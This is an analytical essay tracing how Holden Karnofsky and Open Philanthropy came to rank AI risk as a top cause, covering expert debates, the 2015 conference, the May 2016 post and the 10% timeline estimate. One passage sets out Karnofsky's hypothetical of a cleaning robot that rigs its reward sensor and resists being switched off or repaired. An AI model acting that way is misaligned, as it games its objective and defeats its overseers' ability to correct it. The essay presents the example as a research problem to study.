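Karnofsky's team found the Edge discussion "broadly representative" of the arguments it had seen against worrying about AI, and largely unconvincing. Lanier, for example, argued in his talk that people had wrapped a useful set of techniques in a religious myth, which did economic harm. Automatic translation, he said, depends on examples from millions of human translators, who aren't paid for them. He may well be right, but that doesn't bear on whether a very capable system with a badly specified goal would be dangerous.

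The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another respondent listed by Edge, had just published his own case in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need intentions and a deep understanding of people. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, supplied neither, and he thought developing them would most likely take centuries. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) criticized Brooks and the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed the book, for hardly engaging with Bostrom's ideas.

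MIRI was defending its own position, but it was right about malevolence, since Bostrom's paperclip maker has no ill will towards anybody. Brooks's remark about centuries does address Bostrom's argument, because a danger that remote would have given a funder little to do in 2014. The remark has aged badly, and even then Brooks called the timescale a completely open question.

The forum was also a poor place to look for the best counterargument. Edge listed 18 respondents, and only Russell and Brooks were well known for AI research. The others included physicists, psychologists, a geneticist and several writers. If most of them missed Bostrom's point, that is weak evidence of what a good machine learning researcher could have said against it. Karnofsky's team searched more widely, approaching senior computer scientists and sending people to a conference, but it published only some of its notes,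 so outsiders can't check how good the best objections were.

His claim about tools and agents also needs qualifying. Karnofsky had argued that even a vastly intelligent system could remain a tool. Brooks argued that vastly intelligent systems were nowhere near, so his article is not the counterexample its title suggests. Russell had come closer to Karnofsky's argument in February. He distinguished agents, which make decisions, from "theorem-provers", which only judge whether statements are true, and he thought that people's willingness to act on a theorem-prover's output would limit most of its dangers. Dietterich had said that giving a machine autonomy brings less benefit where decisions can be made slowly.

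So researchers did have ideas like Karnofsky's, and two had shared them with his staff. But neither used them to explain why the field was unconcerned, and Russell was concerned anyway. Karnofsky therefore had good reason to stop believing that the tool idea explained the experts' silence.

He had also changed how he judged the matter. In 2011 he had not trusted his own judgment of MIRI's arguments, but by 2015 he was deciding for himself that AI researchers' objections were weak. He justified this with a new theory that no academic field contained the relevant experts. In his view, the risks combined technical and social questions, did not arise from any recognisable near-term problem and belonged to no branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

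This theory explains the silence well. But people who spend years on a danger are mostly those who found it convincing at the start. If time spent on the subject makes someone an expert, nearly all the experts will be believers, and a sceptic who looked into it for a week and then went back to other work will hardly count. Karnofsky's earlier rule gave too much weight to people who had never considered the argument, but his later one risked discounting those who had considered it and moved on.

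### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Open Philanthropy paused its investigation to wait for the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Steinhardt and a colleague, Howie Lempel, attended for Open Philanthropy. An open letter followed. Its signatories recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and wrote that such systems "must do what we want them to do".

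The list of signatories provided what Karnofsky had found missing in 2012. It included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in deep learning, as well as the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the heads of several scientific associations. Bostrom, Musk and Hawking signed too.

But a person could sign this letter without accepting anything in *Superintelligence*. An attached document listed many research topics, including law, economics, computer security, and the possibility of losing control of a superintelligent system. It also quoted the earlier expert panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, along with the panel's view that more research would be valuable. Dietterich signed, and so did Mitchell, who a year earlier had said any significant concern was decades away.

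Karnofsky acknowledged in the memoir that the letter was broad and did not clearly endorse Bostrom's arguments. His team's August study gives a clever argument for taking it seriously anyway. If the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason for concern. If they didn't, they had signed, without comment, a letter whose attachment raised the issue, which suggested they had not engaged with it. That would also be a reason to invest in preparation, because the people best placed to examine the problem might not be doing so.

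An argument that reaches the same conclusion from opposite facts deserves suspicion, but this one can be defended because some of the signatories could have published a careful rebuttal, which would have counted against the cause. Open Philanthropy found no such rebuttal. Still, a signatory who privately thought Bostrom was mistaken had no need to say so before signing, because the letter contained no claim about him. Karnofsky probably learned more from the reports of people who were in the room than from the letter, and he says he relied on those reports, but they are not public.

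Accounts from the time give the conference more weight than the book. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and pointed to the letter and to Musk's gift. It mentioned *Superintelligence* only as the source of arguments that staff had wanted mainstream researchers' views on. Eighteen months later, the memoir described the conference as "another major update" and the reaction to the book as the most dramatic one. The difference may only reflect the purpose of each text, since the March post was a brief progress report on many risks. But accounts written closer to the events are usually more reliable, and by those accounts the conference mattered at least as much as the book.

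Both events persuaded Karnofsky that the risk was real, but they also weakened the case for prioritizing it. He worried that they had persuaded others too, and that the field would no longer be neglected by the time he saw its importance. This was one reason Open Philanthropy still ranked biosecurity first in March, although it thought AI might be the more threatening of the two. Another was that biosecurity was a better fit for a full-time specialist.

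By August, part of that doubt had gone, after the Future of Life Institute received about 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million, roughly ten times Musk's gift. The background study that month recommended *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, but said that staff did not endorse all of it. They called the scenario "highly speculative". They also discussed dangers that were not Bostrom's main subject, such as governments using AI for surveillance or war. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu and an adviser to the funder, had suggested that military uses might be among the most serious and least studied risks. The research topics the study highlighted came from Amodei and Steinhardt.

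Open Philanthropy had meanwhile started consulting Bostrom. *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (Open Philanthropy, 2015) records his interview with Nick Beckstead. Bostrom advised that research useful in the near term would probably get funded anyway, so philanthropists should lean towards stranger problems that would arise only with human-level or superhuman AI. He suggested choosing capable people over promising projects. He also thought that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development would be clearly good on balance, because the safety field was so much smaller. Bostrom's ideas were a direct influence here, but on how to spend money in a cause that Karnofsky already took seriously.

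Karnofsky would probably have reached that point without the book, though perhaps later. He was leaning that way in June 2014, and the conference tested his guess separately from the book. The main doubt, which Karnofsky's writings don't settle, is whether the conference would have drawn the same people, or taken place at all, if Bostrom's book had not made the subject respectable a few months earlier.

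### Machine learning and slow feedback

Karnofsky also gave reasons that had little to do with Bostrom. MIRI had improved its operations, and he had grown more positive about the effective altruism community. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning had also led him to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. This weakened his old objection more than the book could, because it gave him a technical reason to think the objection might be wrong, while the reception of *Superintelligence* suggested only that experts did not share it.

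The change in Karnofsky's views that reached furthest beyond AI was about what he called feedback loops, which meant trying something, seeing how it goes, adjusting it and trying again. In 2007 he thought that one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable by itself, and that good ideas came from many rounds of trial and correction or from competition that eliminated failures. He had hoped that GiveWell would bring some of this discipline to charity through measurement and open criticism. Work on AI risk seemed to him a particularly strong example of what to avoid, because nobody can try out a superintelligent machine, watch it go wrong and start again.

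His reading of history softened this view. Staff had reviewed 100 claimed successes of philanthropy for GiveWell Labs, and he was surprised by how many impressive ones had come close to the original vision with little feedback. Research institutions such as Bell Labs and DARPA also seemed to him to have produced great value by aiming at distant goals with very little competition or accountability. He was also struck that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had used simple logic to reach conclusions his contemporaries found repugnant. Bentham opposed slavery and called for equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. Karnofsky had expected that kind of reasoning to produce many embarrassing errors, but he found no obvious ones.

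His experience with charities pushed him the same way. Measuring their results turned out to be much harder than he had expected, which by his old standards should have made him more pessimistic about them. But when he visited their projects, he found fewer problems than he had feared and became less pessimistic.

The historical evidence is weak. People remember Bentham partly because later generations came to agree with him, and they have forgotten many reformers who reasoned just as simply and were wrong. Karnofsky knew about this survivorship bias and answered that the successes came from a few very large foundations, not from a vast number of attempts, and that many of the scientists he admired had been right repeatedly, sometimes in unrelated fields. Those are sensible replies, but he had not kept good records of what he read and could not count the hits and misses, and GiveWell would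 not have accepted such evidence from a charity.

There is also a risk of counting the same evidence twice. Karnofsky wrote that his new view of feedback loops had "both influenced and been influenced by" his views on AI and effective altruism. He came to see AI risk as a case where people had reasoned their way to an important truth before anyone else. That made him more willing to trust reasoning without feedback, and so more willing to work on AI risk. Each step is understandable, but it was far too early to know whether work on AI would help, so the case could not yet confirm that such reasoning works. He still thought it unwise to back an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw.

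### How far to trust the memoir

Karnofsky's account mostly matches the other documents available to check it. His 2012 post contains the doubts he later attributed to himself, he quoted his June 2014 note accurately, and the March 2015 update confirms that the conference was important. He marked many statements as recollections or beliefs. He also admitted things that did not obviously reflect well on him, including that he had misread the experts' silence for years.

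Other parts depend on his memory alone. He wrote that he would "have strongly predicted" a hostile reception for the book among AI researchers. People tend to exaggerate such surprises once they know the outcome, and his colleague had noticed the growing interest in June. The prediction is still believable, since researchers may dismiss an argument more readily if they have never thought about it.

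The memoir also discusses whether he should have changed his mind sooner. Karnofsky said he knew of no good way to tell, but he did not feel that he should have. He had listened to the other side, understood its basic logic and asked himself whether he was being stubborn or avoiding low-status people. He thought he had changed his mind mainly because of new observations.

If the decisive evidence arrived in 2014 and 2015, as that explanation implies, his 2012 position was reasonable when he held it. But some of the evidence was already available. MIRI's staff had told him that Tallinn had looked for a rebuttal and found none, and Muehlhauser had admitted that MIRI had hardly sought endorsements. Either remark could have led him to ask AI researchers directly whether they had a rebuttal, but his staff did not begin those interviews until February 2014.

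## What case did the May 2016 post make for putting AI risk first?

By 2016 Karnofsky no longer believed that AI researchers had an unpublished rebuttal to the worries about AI. That removed a reason to stay out of the field, but he still had to show that AI deserved more senior staff time than pandemics or prisons. He made that case on 6 May in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, going through Open Philanthropy's three criteria in turn.

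He expected AI to do more good than harm, for instance by improving medical diagnosis and making roads safer. He also thought the systems of 2016 did not pose the dangers he had in mind. He concentrated on the dangers of later systems because he considered work on them the most neglected part of AI research.

### Misuse, accidents and lost jobs

Misuse risk is the danger that people will use AI for bad ends. Karnofsky worried that AI could speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology, which terrorists or an authoritarian government might then acquire. He called the potential damage "nearly limitless" and thought it could be permanent. He did not estimate how likely this was, and he warned against letting such scenarios dominate thinking about AI.

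He wrote more about accident risk, which is harm from systems that do things their makers did not intend. As AI systems get better at pursuing goals, they will probably pursue them in ways their designers don't expect or understand. The designers may have specified the goal badly, or the system may fail to detect that its circumstances have changed. Harmful behaviour can be hard to tell from clever behaviour, and some of it may appear only in complicated real situations, so testing won't catch it. Institutions racing to deploy powerful systems may also skip precautions.

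Karnofsky's "rough impression" was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, given that people would take measures to prevent it. Because he assumed precautions, his view does not contradict MIRI's warnings about what would happen without them, but his high ranking of the cause clearly did not depend on MIRI's pessimism. He had found very large disagreements about accident risk and said he could imagine changing his own view within a year. Dewey (2017) described the same spread of opinion in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Some researchers expected ordinary AI work to solve the problems, others saw many problems that nobody knew how to approach, and most were somewhere in between.

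Karnofsky also discussed the risk that automation would increase inequality and leave many people with worse jobs. He gave this a lower priority because it would probably develop gradually, was less likely to become a global catastrophe, and already received more attention.

### Why a 10% chance could be enough

In a companion post published the same day, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. At 10%, it probably won't happen in that time, but he argued that the stakes more than made up for this. For comparison, the largest US policy changes that Open Philanthropy had discussed, which he also considered unlikely, might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

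He published no calculation, but a simple one with illustrative figures shows how the argument works. Suppose a policy reform would be worth $300 billion a year and, generously, is certain to succeed. A cause with a 10% chance of being relevant must then have stakes above $3 trillion a year to have a higher expected value. That was about 4% of world output in 2016, which was roughly $75 trillion. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would affect a far larger share.

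The comparison gets much closer once it includes the chance that transformative AI goes badly. If that chance is 5% and a catastrophe would permanently end all economic output, a 10% chance of transformative AI gives an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.05 × $75 trillion, or $375 billion a year, slightly more than the value of the reform. Karnofsky was highly confident only that the chance of transformative AI was at least 1%, and at 1% the expected loss falls to $37.5 billion a year.

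Counting the deaths, or the generations who would never live, would raise the AI figures enormously. The argument therefore depends on both the 10% and how much weight a funder gives to such losses. The calculation also compares only what is at stake, not how much of it a grant could change.

Karnofsky chose a 20-year window because he thought a philanthropist should treat that timeframe as urgent. He thought philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it supports the gradual growth of a field. A student who began a doctorate on a grant in 2017, for example, might finish in 2022 and lead a research group by 2030. A funder that waited until transformative AI looked close would find few experienced people to support.

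In a footnote to the May post, Karnofsky wrote that a few other causes were about as important as AI risk, though none more so. In the companion post, he listed other developments that might transform the world, including very cheap clean energy, far better control over human biology, and pandemics. Apart from pandemics, he thought few of them were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years, and he suspected fast progress in AI could speed up almost any of them. He admitted that he had not investigated many of them to his satisfaction. He therefore needed the other two criteria, as well as importance, to put AI first.

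### How neglected was the field?

Dewey's survey of the field's researchers, funders and institutions was directly relevant to Karnofsky's fear that AI risk was no longer neglected. Karnofsky summarised the results in the May post and promised a fuller document later, which he expected to be largely consistent with the overview Open Philanthropy had published the year before.

In that earlier map, part of the 2015 background study, Open Philanthropy had listed only five organisations besides funders:

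- MIRI, with revenue of about $1.24 million in 2014
- the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, with a budget of about $1 million in 2013
- the Future of Life Institute
- the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge
- the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford

The last three were too new to have budget figures, and three of the five worked on other risks as well.

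*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) supports the claim that AI risk was neglected. It estimates total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The figures for companies are very rough, and the totals cover only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, leaving out mainstream research on checking and controlling software, some of which might help. Even if the true total was several times larger, it was a small fraction of the $1 billion that Karnofsky reported OpenAI's funders had committed. But spending had almost quadrupled in two years, so the field might not stay neglected for long.

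Karnofsky was more concerned about who did the work than about total spending. Most of the existing groups had links to the effective altruism community, and few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research. Mainstream researchers had little incentive from their field to think about the risks. He wanted top AI researchers to take a leading part in this work. He also wanted institutions with policy expertise to consider how governments and companies should respond if transformative AI came closer, and what the warning signs would be.

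Musk was by then devoting his time and significant funding to OpenAI, a new nonprofit AI research company that also aimed to reduce the risks. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size concerned with these risks. Some governments were interested but seemed to face heavy constraints.

OpenAI could be evidence for or against the claim that AI risk was neglected. Musk's move made further large gifts to the independent groups less likely, but if OpenAI spent even 1% of its $1 billion on safety, that $10 million would exceed the whole field's estimated spending for 2016. Karnofsky conceded that the well-funded AI laboratories might pursue every useful line of work and make his own plans unnecessary. That had not happened by the end of 2016, when *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* credited OpenAI and Google Brain, another large AI laboratory, with the equivalent of only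 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers. On the evidence available in May 2016, he was right to call the cause neglected.

### Could anyone do useful work yet?

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest doubt. He thought that transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away, and that work on something so distant and poorly understood might easily be futile. He had given particular weight to the argument that methods would change so much before such AI arrived that current technical work wouldn't apply to it. In the 2015 study, Open Philanthropy had raised a related worry, that other people would do the most important work later, when the danger was closer and easier to understand.

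His doubt weakened partly because his view of timing had changed. If transformative AI arrives within 20 years, its methods are more likely to resemble today's, so today's research is more likely to apply. A funder that cares most about this early scenario can choose its grants for it, even if they would be wasted if AI takes a century. This is a reasonable way to plan under uncertainty, but the 10% estimate then supports both the importance of the cause and its tractability. If the estimate is far too high, the case weakens on both criteria.

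His other reason did not depend on timing. After more conversations about open technical problems, he came to believe that a substantial amount of work was worth doing however long transformative AI took. He mentioned several kinds:

- getting AI systems to learn what people value, for instance by watching what they do and inferring their goals
- preventing systems that learn from rewards from causing unreasonably far-reaching side effects
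- making machine learning easier to understand, and better at detecting when its inputs have changed
- proving mathematically that a system meets its specification

He also pointed to an approach that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had developed in a series of blog posts.

For readers without a technical background, he explained one problem in reinforcement learning in detail. DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari video games, with the game score as its reward. It could raise the score only by playing well, because it could only press the buttons on the controller.

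A more capable system that acts in the real world might also be able to alter how its reward is measured. Suppose a household robot earns 60 points an hour for cleaning, and the sensor that measures its reward can report at most 100. If the robot learns to make the sensor always report 100, it earns more than it could by cleaning. It would lose this extra reward if somebody switched it off or repaired the sensor, so it also has a reason to prevent both. Karnofsky noted that this formally solves the problem the designers set, though probably not in the way they wanted. A system might find this solution only after becoming quite sophisticated and seeing a great deal of real-world data, so it could behave well in every test and still become dangerous in use.

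To avoid this, designers would need to give the robot the goal of keeping the house clean, which it can observe only indirectly, and have it treat the sensor's reading as evidence of how clean the house is. Nobody then knew how to do this reliably, but researchers could start on the problem with existing methods.

Nine months earlier, in its 2015 study, Open Philanthropy had listed the same behaviour among the reasons for doubting that a badly specified goal would lead to catastrophe, since a machine that sets its own reward to the maximum might do nothing worse. Karnofsky's example is more threatening because his system also resists being shut down. A system would resist if it cared about future reward and understood that people could switch it off, but he did not discuss how likely a real system was to meet both conditions. The example shows that there was a well-defined problem to work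 on, but it is much weaker evidence that the problem would lead to a catastrophe.

### Building a field

Karnofsky also argued that funding could be useful even if particular research projects failed. If Open Philanthropy helped more people with strong technical backgrounds think about AI risk, those people would still be available when the danger became clearer. He compared this with Open Philanthropy's work on immigration and macroeconomic policy, where it supported groups for their leadership and mission without expecting quick results.

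This also explains why he could call the same 20 years urgent when discussing importance and "a relatively long time" when discussing tractability. Twenty years leaves little time to build a field, but it is hard to predict which techniques will matter that far ahead. A funder that trains people doesn't have to make that prediction.

Almost any grant to a capable researcher can be defended as field building, so failures are hard to recognise. Karnofsky set one limit by saying that field building would work best if the people he funded did good and plausibly useful work. Dewey later suggested tracking the field's growth, since nobody could run repeated experiments on the long-term future, but a large field can still work on the wrong problems.

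Karnofsky made a weaker case for work on misuse. He said only that he "preliminarily" saw useful work to do there. He worried that people paid to think and talk about misuse would have an incentive to attract attention to it, which could lead to regulation before anyone knew what to regulate. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably slow useful technology or drive research underground or abroad.

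In response to his own worry, he wrote that AI had already received enough attention to make premature regulation a real risk. He thought careful public analysis might therefore improve decisions, even if it only gave reasons against regulation for the foreseeable future. He also expected technical research to help indirectly. If it showed that accidents were easy to prevent, people could focus on misuse.

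A year later Dewey said of the strategy and policy side, "we're not really sure how to build this field." Karnofsky's team therefore knew least about how to reduce the risk he had described in the most extreme terms. He concluded that the cause was tractable enough given its importance and neglect, which means that his ranking depended mostly on those two criteria.

### The 25 conversations

In roughly the two months before the post, Open Philanthropy tested its views in conversations with AI researchers it had no strong relationship with, making a particular effort to reach sceptics. By 6 May it had requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were with students or junior researchers at leading departments and labs.

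Karnofsky reported finding fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the subject. Most of those with a view seemed to broadly support his team's views and goals, though he noted that they would not necessarily endorse all of them. The conversations made his team slightly more positive about the cause.

The results could have looked better than they were, partly because a few prominent researchers whom the team suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. A couple of the researchers who did talk were highly sceptical. If "a couple" means two, strong sceptics made up 8% of the 25 conversations. If all ten people who had not been interviewed were also strong sceptics, the share would have been 12 out of 35, or 34%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much a few refusals can matter in so small a group.

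The interviewer was also a potential source of grants, which gave researchers a reason to be polite. Many of Karnofsky's conversations were short, and mild approval from people who have hardly considered a question is weak evidence about the answer. In the companion post, he made nearly the same complaint about surveys that ask when advanced AI will arrive, because he thought the respondents were mostly answering off the cuff.

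The conversations were better evidence about how the field would receive a funder than about the size of the risk. They suggested that Open Philanthropy would not meet general hostility from mainstream researchers, which mattered because its plan depended on recruiting them. His slight change of view seems about right. But unlike the three published interviews from 2014, these conversations were confidential, so outsiders could not read what the critics had said.

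### Plans and reservations

The plans followed from the gaps Karnofsky had described. Karnofsky expected to look for four main kinds of grant:

- support for organisations that were already working on the risks
- funding for research on the most important technical problems
- independent analysis of strategy and policy
- fellowships and similar programmes for people who could learn both AI research and the arguments about risk

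He wanted technical experts closely involved in choosing what to fund. Open Philanthropy had joined the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme partly because a panel of experts selected the projects, and he wrote that it would have stayed out if nontechnical staff had selected them. He also preferred work that would be useful in many possible futures, because he did not think anyone could predict what form transformative AI would take.

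He was unusually open about what might go wrong. He thought that efforts to publicise the risks had already contributed to crude and inaccurate media coverage. More of it could encourage premature regulation, and researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. He also feared that promoting research that leading AI researchers didn't support would make the whole subject look less serious. He thought it was easy to do harm in this field, and that the best protection was to know both the leading AI researchers and the people most worried about risk. This helps explain why he wanted so much staff time for a cause with few grants ready to make.

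His other reservations were about the substance of the case. He wrote that the timing estimate was highly debatable, and that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing each other's views. It might be futile to plan for something so distant. Catastrophic accidents might also prove fairly easy to prevent, in which case the early work would look like a poor use of resources.

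Dewey was relaxed about this last possibility, saying "that seems pretty good" if people built a field and then found the problems easier than expected. That would be good news for the world, but the money and staff time could have gone to another cause. Karnofsky took that concern more seriously. He replied that a philanthropist in his position should be willing to take major risks and that this one was worth taking, without trying to rebut each reservation. His reply justifies accepting a high chance of failure in general, but it does not help decide whether AI was a better risk than the alternatives.

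### What Karnofsky cited and what he kept private

Karnofsky cited other writing fairly often, but he relied mainly on Open Philanthropy's own work:

| Writing | What he used it for |
|---|---|
| The companion post by Karnofsky | The definition of transformative AI and the 10% estimate |
| The 2015 background study by Open Philanthropy | A fuller account of accident risks, and the earlier map of the field |
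| *Hits-Based Giving* | A reason to act without confidence of success |
| Open Philanthropy's case studies of past philanthropy | Evidence that slow, long-term support can pay off |
| Christiano's blog posts | Examples of technical problems |
| *Superintelligence* | An example of existing work on strategy |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (added in June) | Further reading on technical problems |

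Karnofsky later said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had dramatically changed his mind, but he didn't cite it to support any step of the post's argument. He mentioned the book once, to illustrate the Future of Humanity Institute's work, and named MIRI only as a place where Dewey had been a research associate. Bostrom's ideas still entered the argument indirectly, because the 2015 study took its main accident scenario from the book. Karnofsky was trying to win over mainstream AI researchers, so he had a reason not to rely on writers whom many of them distrusted. He was also saving the history of his own views for a later post. His citations are therefore better evidence of how he wanted to present the case than of what had persuaded him.

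Readers could check some of Karnofsky's reasoning for themselves, because he explained in the post why large stakes can outweigh a low probability, why a system might tamper with its reward, and why a field needs years to grow. Much of the rest depended on information he did not share. He admitted in a footnote that he could not systematically support his opening claim that AI was among the most dynamic areas of science. He had long doubted that anyone could say anything useful about the future of technology, and he attributed his change of mind partly to spare-time reading that he hoped to write up later that year. His evidence from the history of philanthropy was also incomplete. He expected to publish an updated summary by the end of 2016, but he reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that it had not appeared and might not appear in 2017 either.

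The private evidence mattered most for tractability, where Karnofsky had changed his mind. He had learned about the open technical problems largely through conversations, but he named the problems, so other researchers could judge them. Readers had much less evidence for the timing estimate. In the companion post, Karnofsky wrote that the estimate rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations" and that he did not expect the post to be highly convincing on that point.

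## Where did the estimate of a 10% chance within 20 years come from?

Karnofsky's estimate came mainly from private discussions with three AI researchers who were also his close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He explained this in his companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which also covers the public evidence: a survey of AI scientists, comparisons between computers and the brain, the history of failed predictions, and recent results in deep learning. He put the survey and the brain comparisons first because he thought readers would expect them to be the most useful, but he gave them much less weight than the private discussions.

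### What counts as transformative AI?

Karnofsky defined transformative AI twice. The rough comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition and used it for his predictions. AI would count as transformative if it fitted at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
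- It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment worldwide in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It was itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

He thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implied the other. For instance, a machine that could do most jobs might change little if governments banned its use.

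Bostrom had defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Karnofsky wanted a term based on AI's effect on the world, whether or not the AI resembled a human mind, and he used "transformative AI". A system that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously even if it was poor at everything else. Its benefits and risks could differ from those of a superintelligence, and he did not want to overlook them. The broader term also affected his view of timing, because it allowed for many routes to transformative AI, some of which would not require reproducing most of what the brain does.

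A broad category of outcomes is at least as likely as any narrower one within it. If three independent routes to transformative AI each had a 4% chance of success within 20 years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. Some routes would not lead to the danger Bostrom described. A leap in surveillance, for example, could transform the world without any machine escaping human control. Karnofsky's 10% was therefore not an estimate of the chance of superintelligence, and he could consistently have thought Bostrom's scenario much less likely.

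### At least 10%, or at least 1%

Karnofsky called very high uncertainty the only defensible position on timing. He put the chance of transformative AI within the 20 years to 2036 at 10% or more, and was more confident that it was at least 1%.

He called the 10% figure "moderately robust", meaning that it would probably survive further study. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce at least 1%.

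Karnofsky did not say how far above 10% his own best guess was, or by what year he thought transformative AI would be more likely than not. A minimum was enough for his purpose, because he only needed to know whether the chance was large enough to justify making AI risk a top priority. But giving only a minimum also makes the claim hard to test, since people who put the chance at 12% or at 60% could all have agreed with him.

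### Surveys and the computing power of the brain

Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012, was then working for Open Philanthropy. He reviewed the published forecasts in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), which he revised several times in 2016. He did no new literature search, because he had followed this small field since 2011. He relied heavily on AI Impacts, a project where Katja Grace and Paul Christiano had published much of the recent work. Christiano also advised Open Philanthropy, so Karnofsky got even the public evidence partly through people he knew.

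Muehlhauser found only one survey whose participants were mainstream AI scientists chosen by an objective standard. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, and Muehlhauser reported these results:

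| Chance that such AI exists | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The means are later because some respondents gave very distant dates. By either measure, the 10% date fell before 2036. Karnofsky also thought high-level machine intelligence was mostly a harder standard to meet than transformative AI, so the survey supported his figure. However, the question told respondents to assume science would continue without major disruption, which is not certain.

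Karnofsky did not trust the survey much, even though its results matched his own view. He believed most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could study. People who think about advanced AI might also be unusually enthusiastic about it, which would make their dates too early. Or they might be projecting past progress forward without allowing for the money and people then entering the field, which would make their dates too late. Stuart Russell had estimated that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

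Some prominent researchers thought advanced AI was much further away. Andrew Ng had said it might take hundreds or thousands of years, and had compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng could be right about some forms of AI, but he could not find a systematic argument for such a long delay.

Muehlhauser raised another possible problem with expert forecasts, which is that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems to need a clear path and anything later seems overconfident. From a chart of published predictions, he judged by eye that the median predicted date had moved later by about a year for every year that passed, which is what one would expect if forecasters were following this habit.

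The other common method is to estimate how much computing the human brain does and work out when a computer could match it at a reasonable price. One version, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that computing power equal to the brain's already cost about $3 an hour. Another gave dates between 2027 and 2055 for AI that could compete with a person earning $100 an hour, and one estimate was as late as 2087.

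Muehlhauser put very little weight on these comparisons. Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that survived outdoors and helped others build a home. The projections roughly agreed with the expert survey, but were so well known that they may have influenced the experts' answers.

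Muehlhauser's own 70% confidence interval for high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years. That range is compatible with Karnofsky's 10% chance within 20 years, but also with a much lower chance. Muehlhauser had also noticed that when he changed someone's mind about one part of a forecast, their overall date rarely moved. He suspected that people's dates didn't come from the reasons they gave, and that this might be true of his own forecasts. The same doubt applies to Karnofsky's account of his estimate.

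### Had AI researchers been wrong before?

A common objection was that AI researchers had always promised too much. Muehlhauser tested this in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* by going back to many of the original predictions. He concluded that excitement about AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

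Other famous examples were less damning than people assume. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

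In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, opinion was already divided on when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A second boom in the 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", narrow programs with commercial uses.

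Karnofsky concluded from this that there had been at least one false alarm, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed it at the time. But he saw little sign of another since the 1970s, so he did not think the history gave him much extra reason to discount researchers' views. This is too generous to the researchers, because after 1973 they rarely predicted that human-level AI would come soon. Their record since then shows that they had become cautious, not that they can be trusted when they are optimistic.

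Karnofsky also agreed, to some degree, that a claim this dramatic needed unusually strong evidence, but pointed out that two comparable transitions had happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. Two transitions in 10,000 years is a rate of about 0.4% per 20 years, while one in 300 years is nearly 7%. He could argue for the higher rate because each transition had sped up innovation, but both rates are below 10%, so he needed evidence about AI itself to support his estimate.

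### What deep learning suggested

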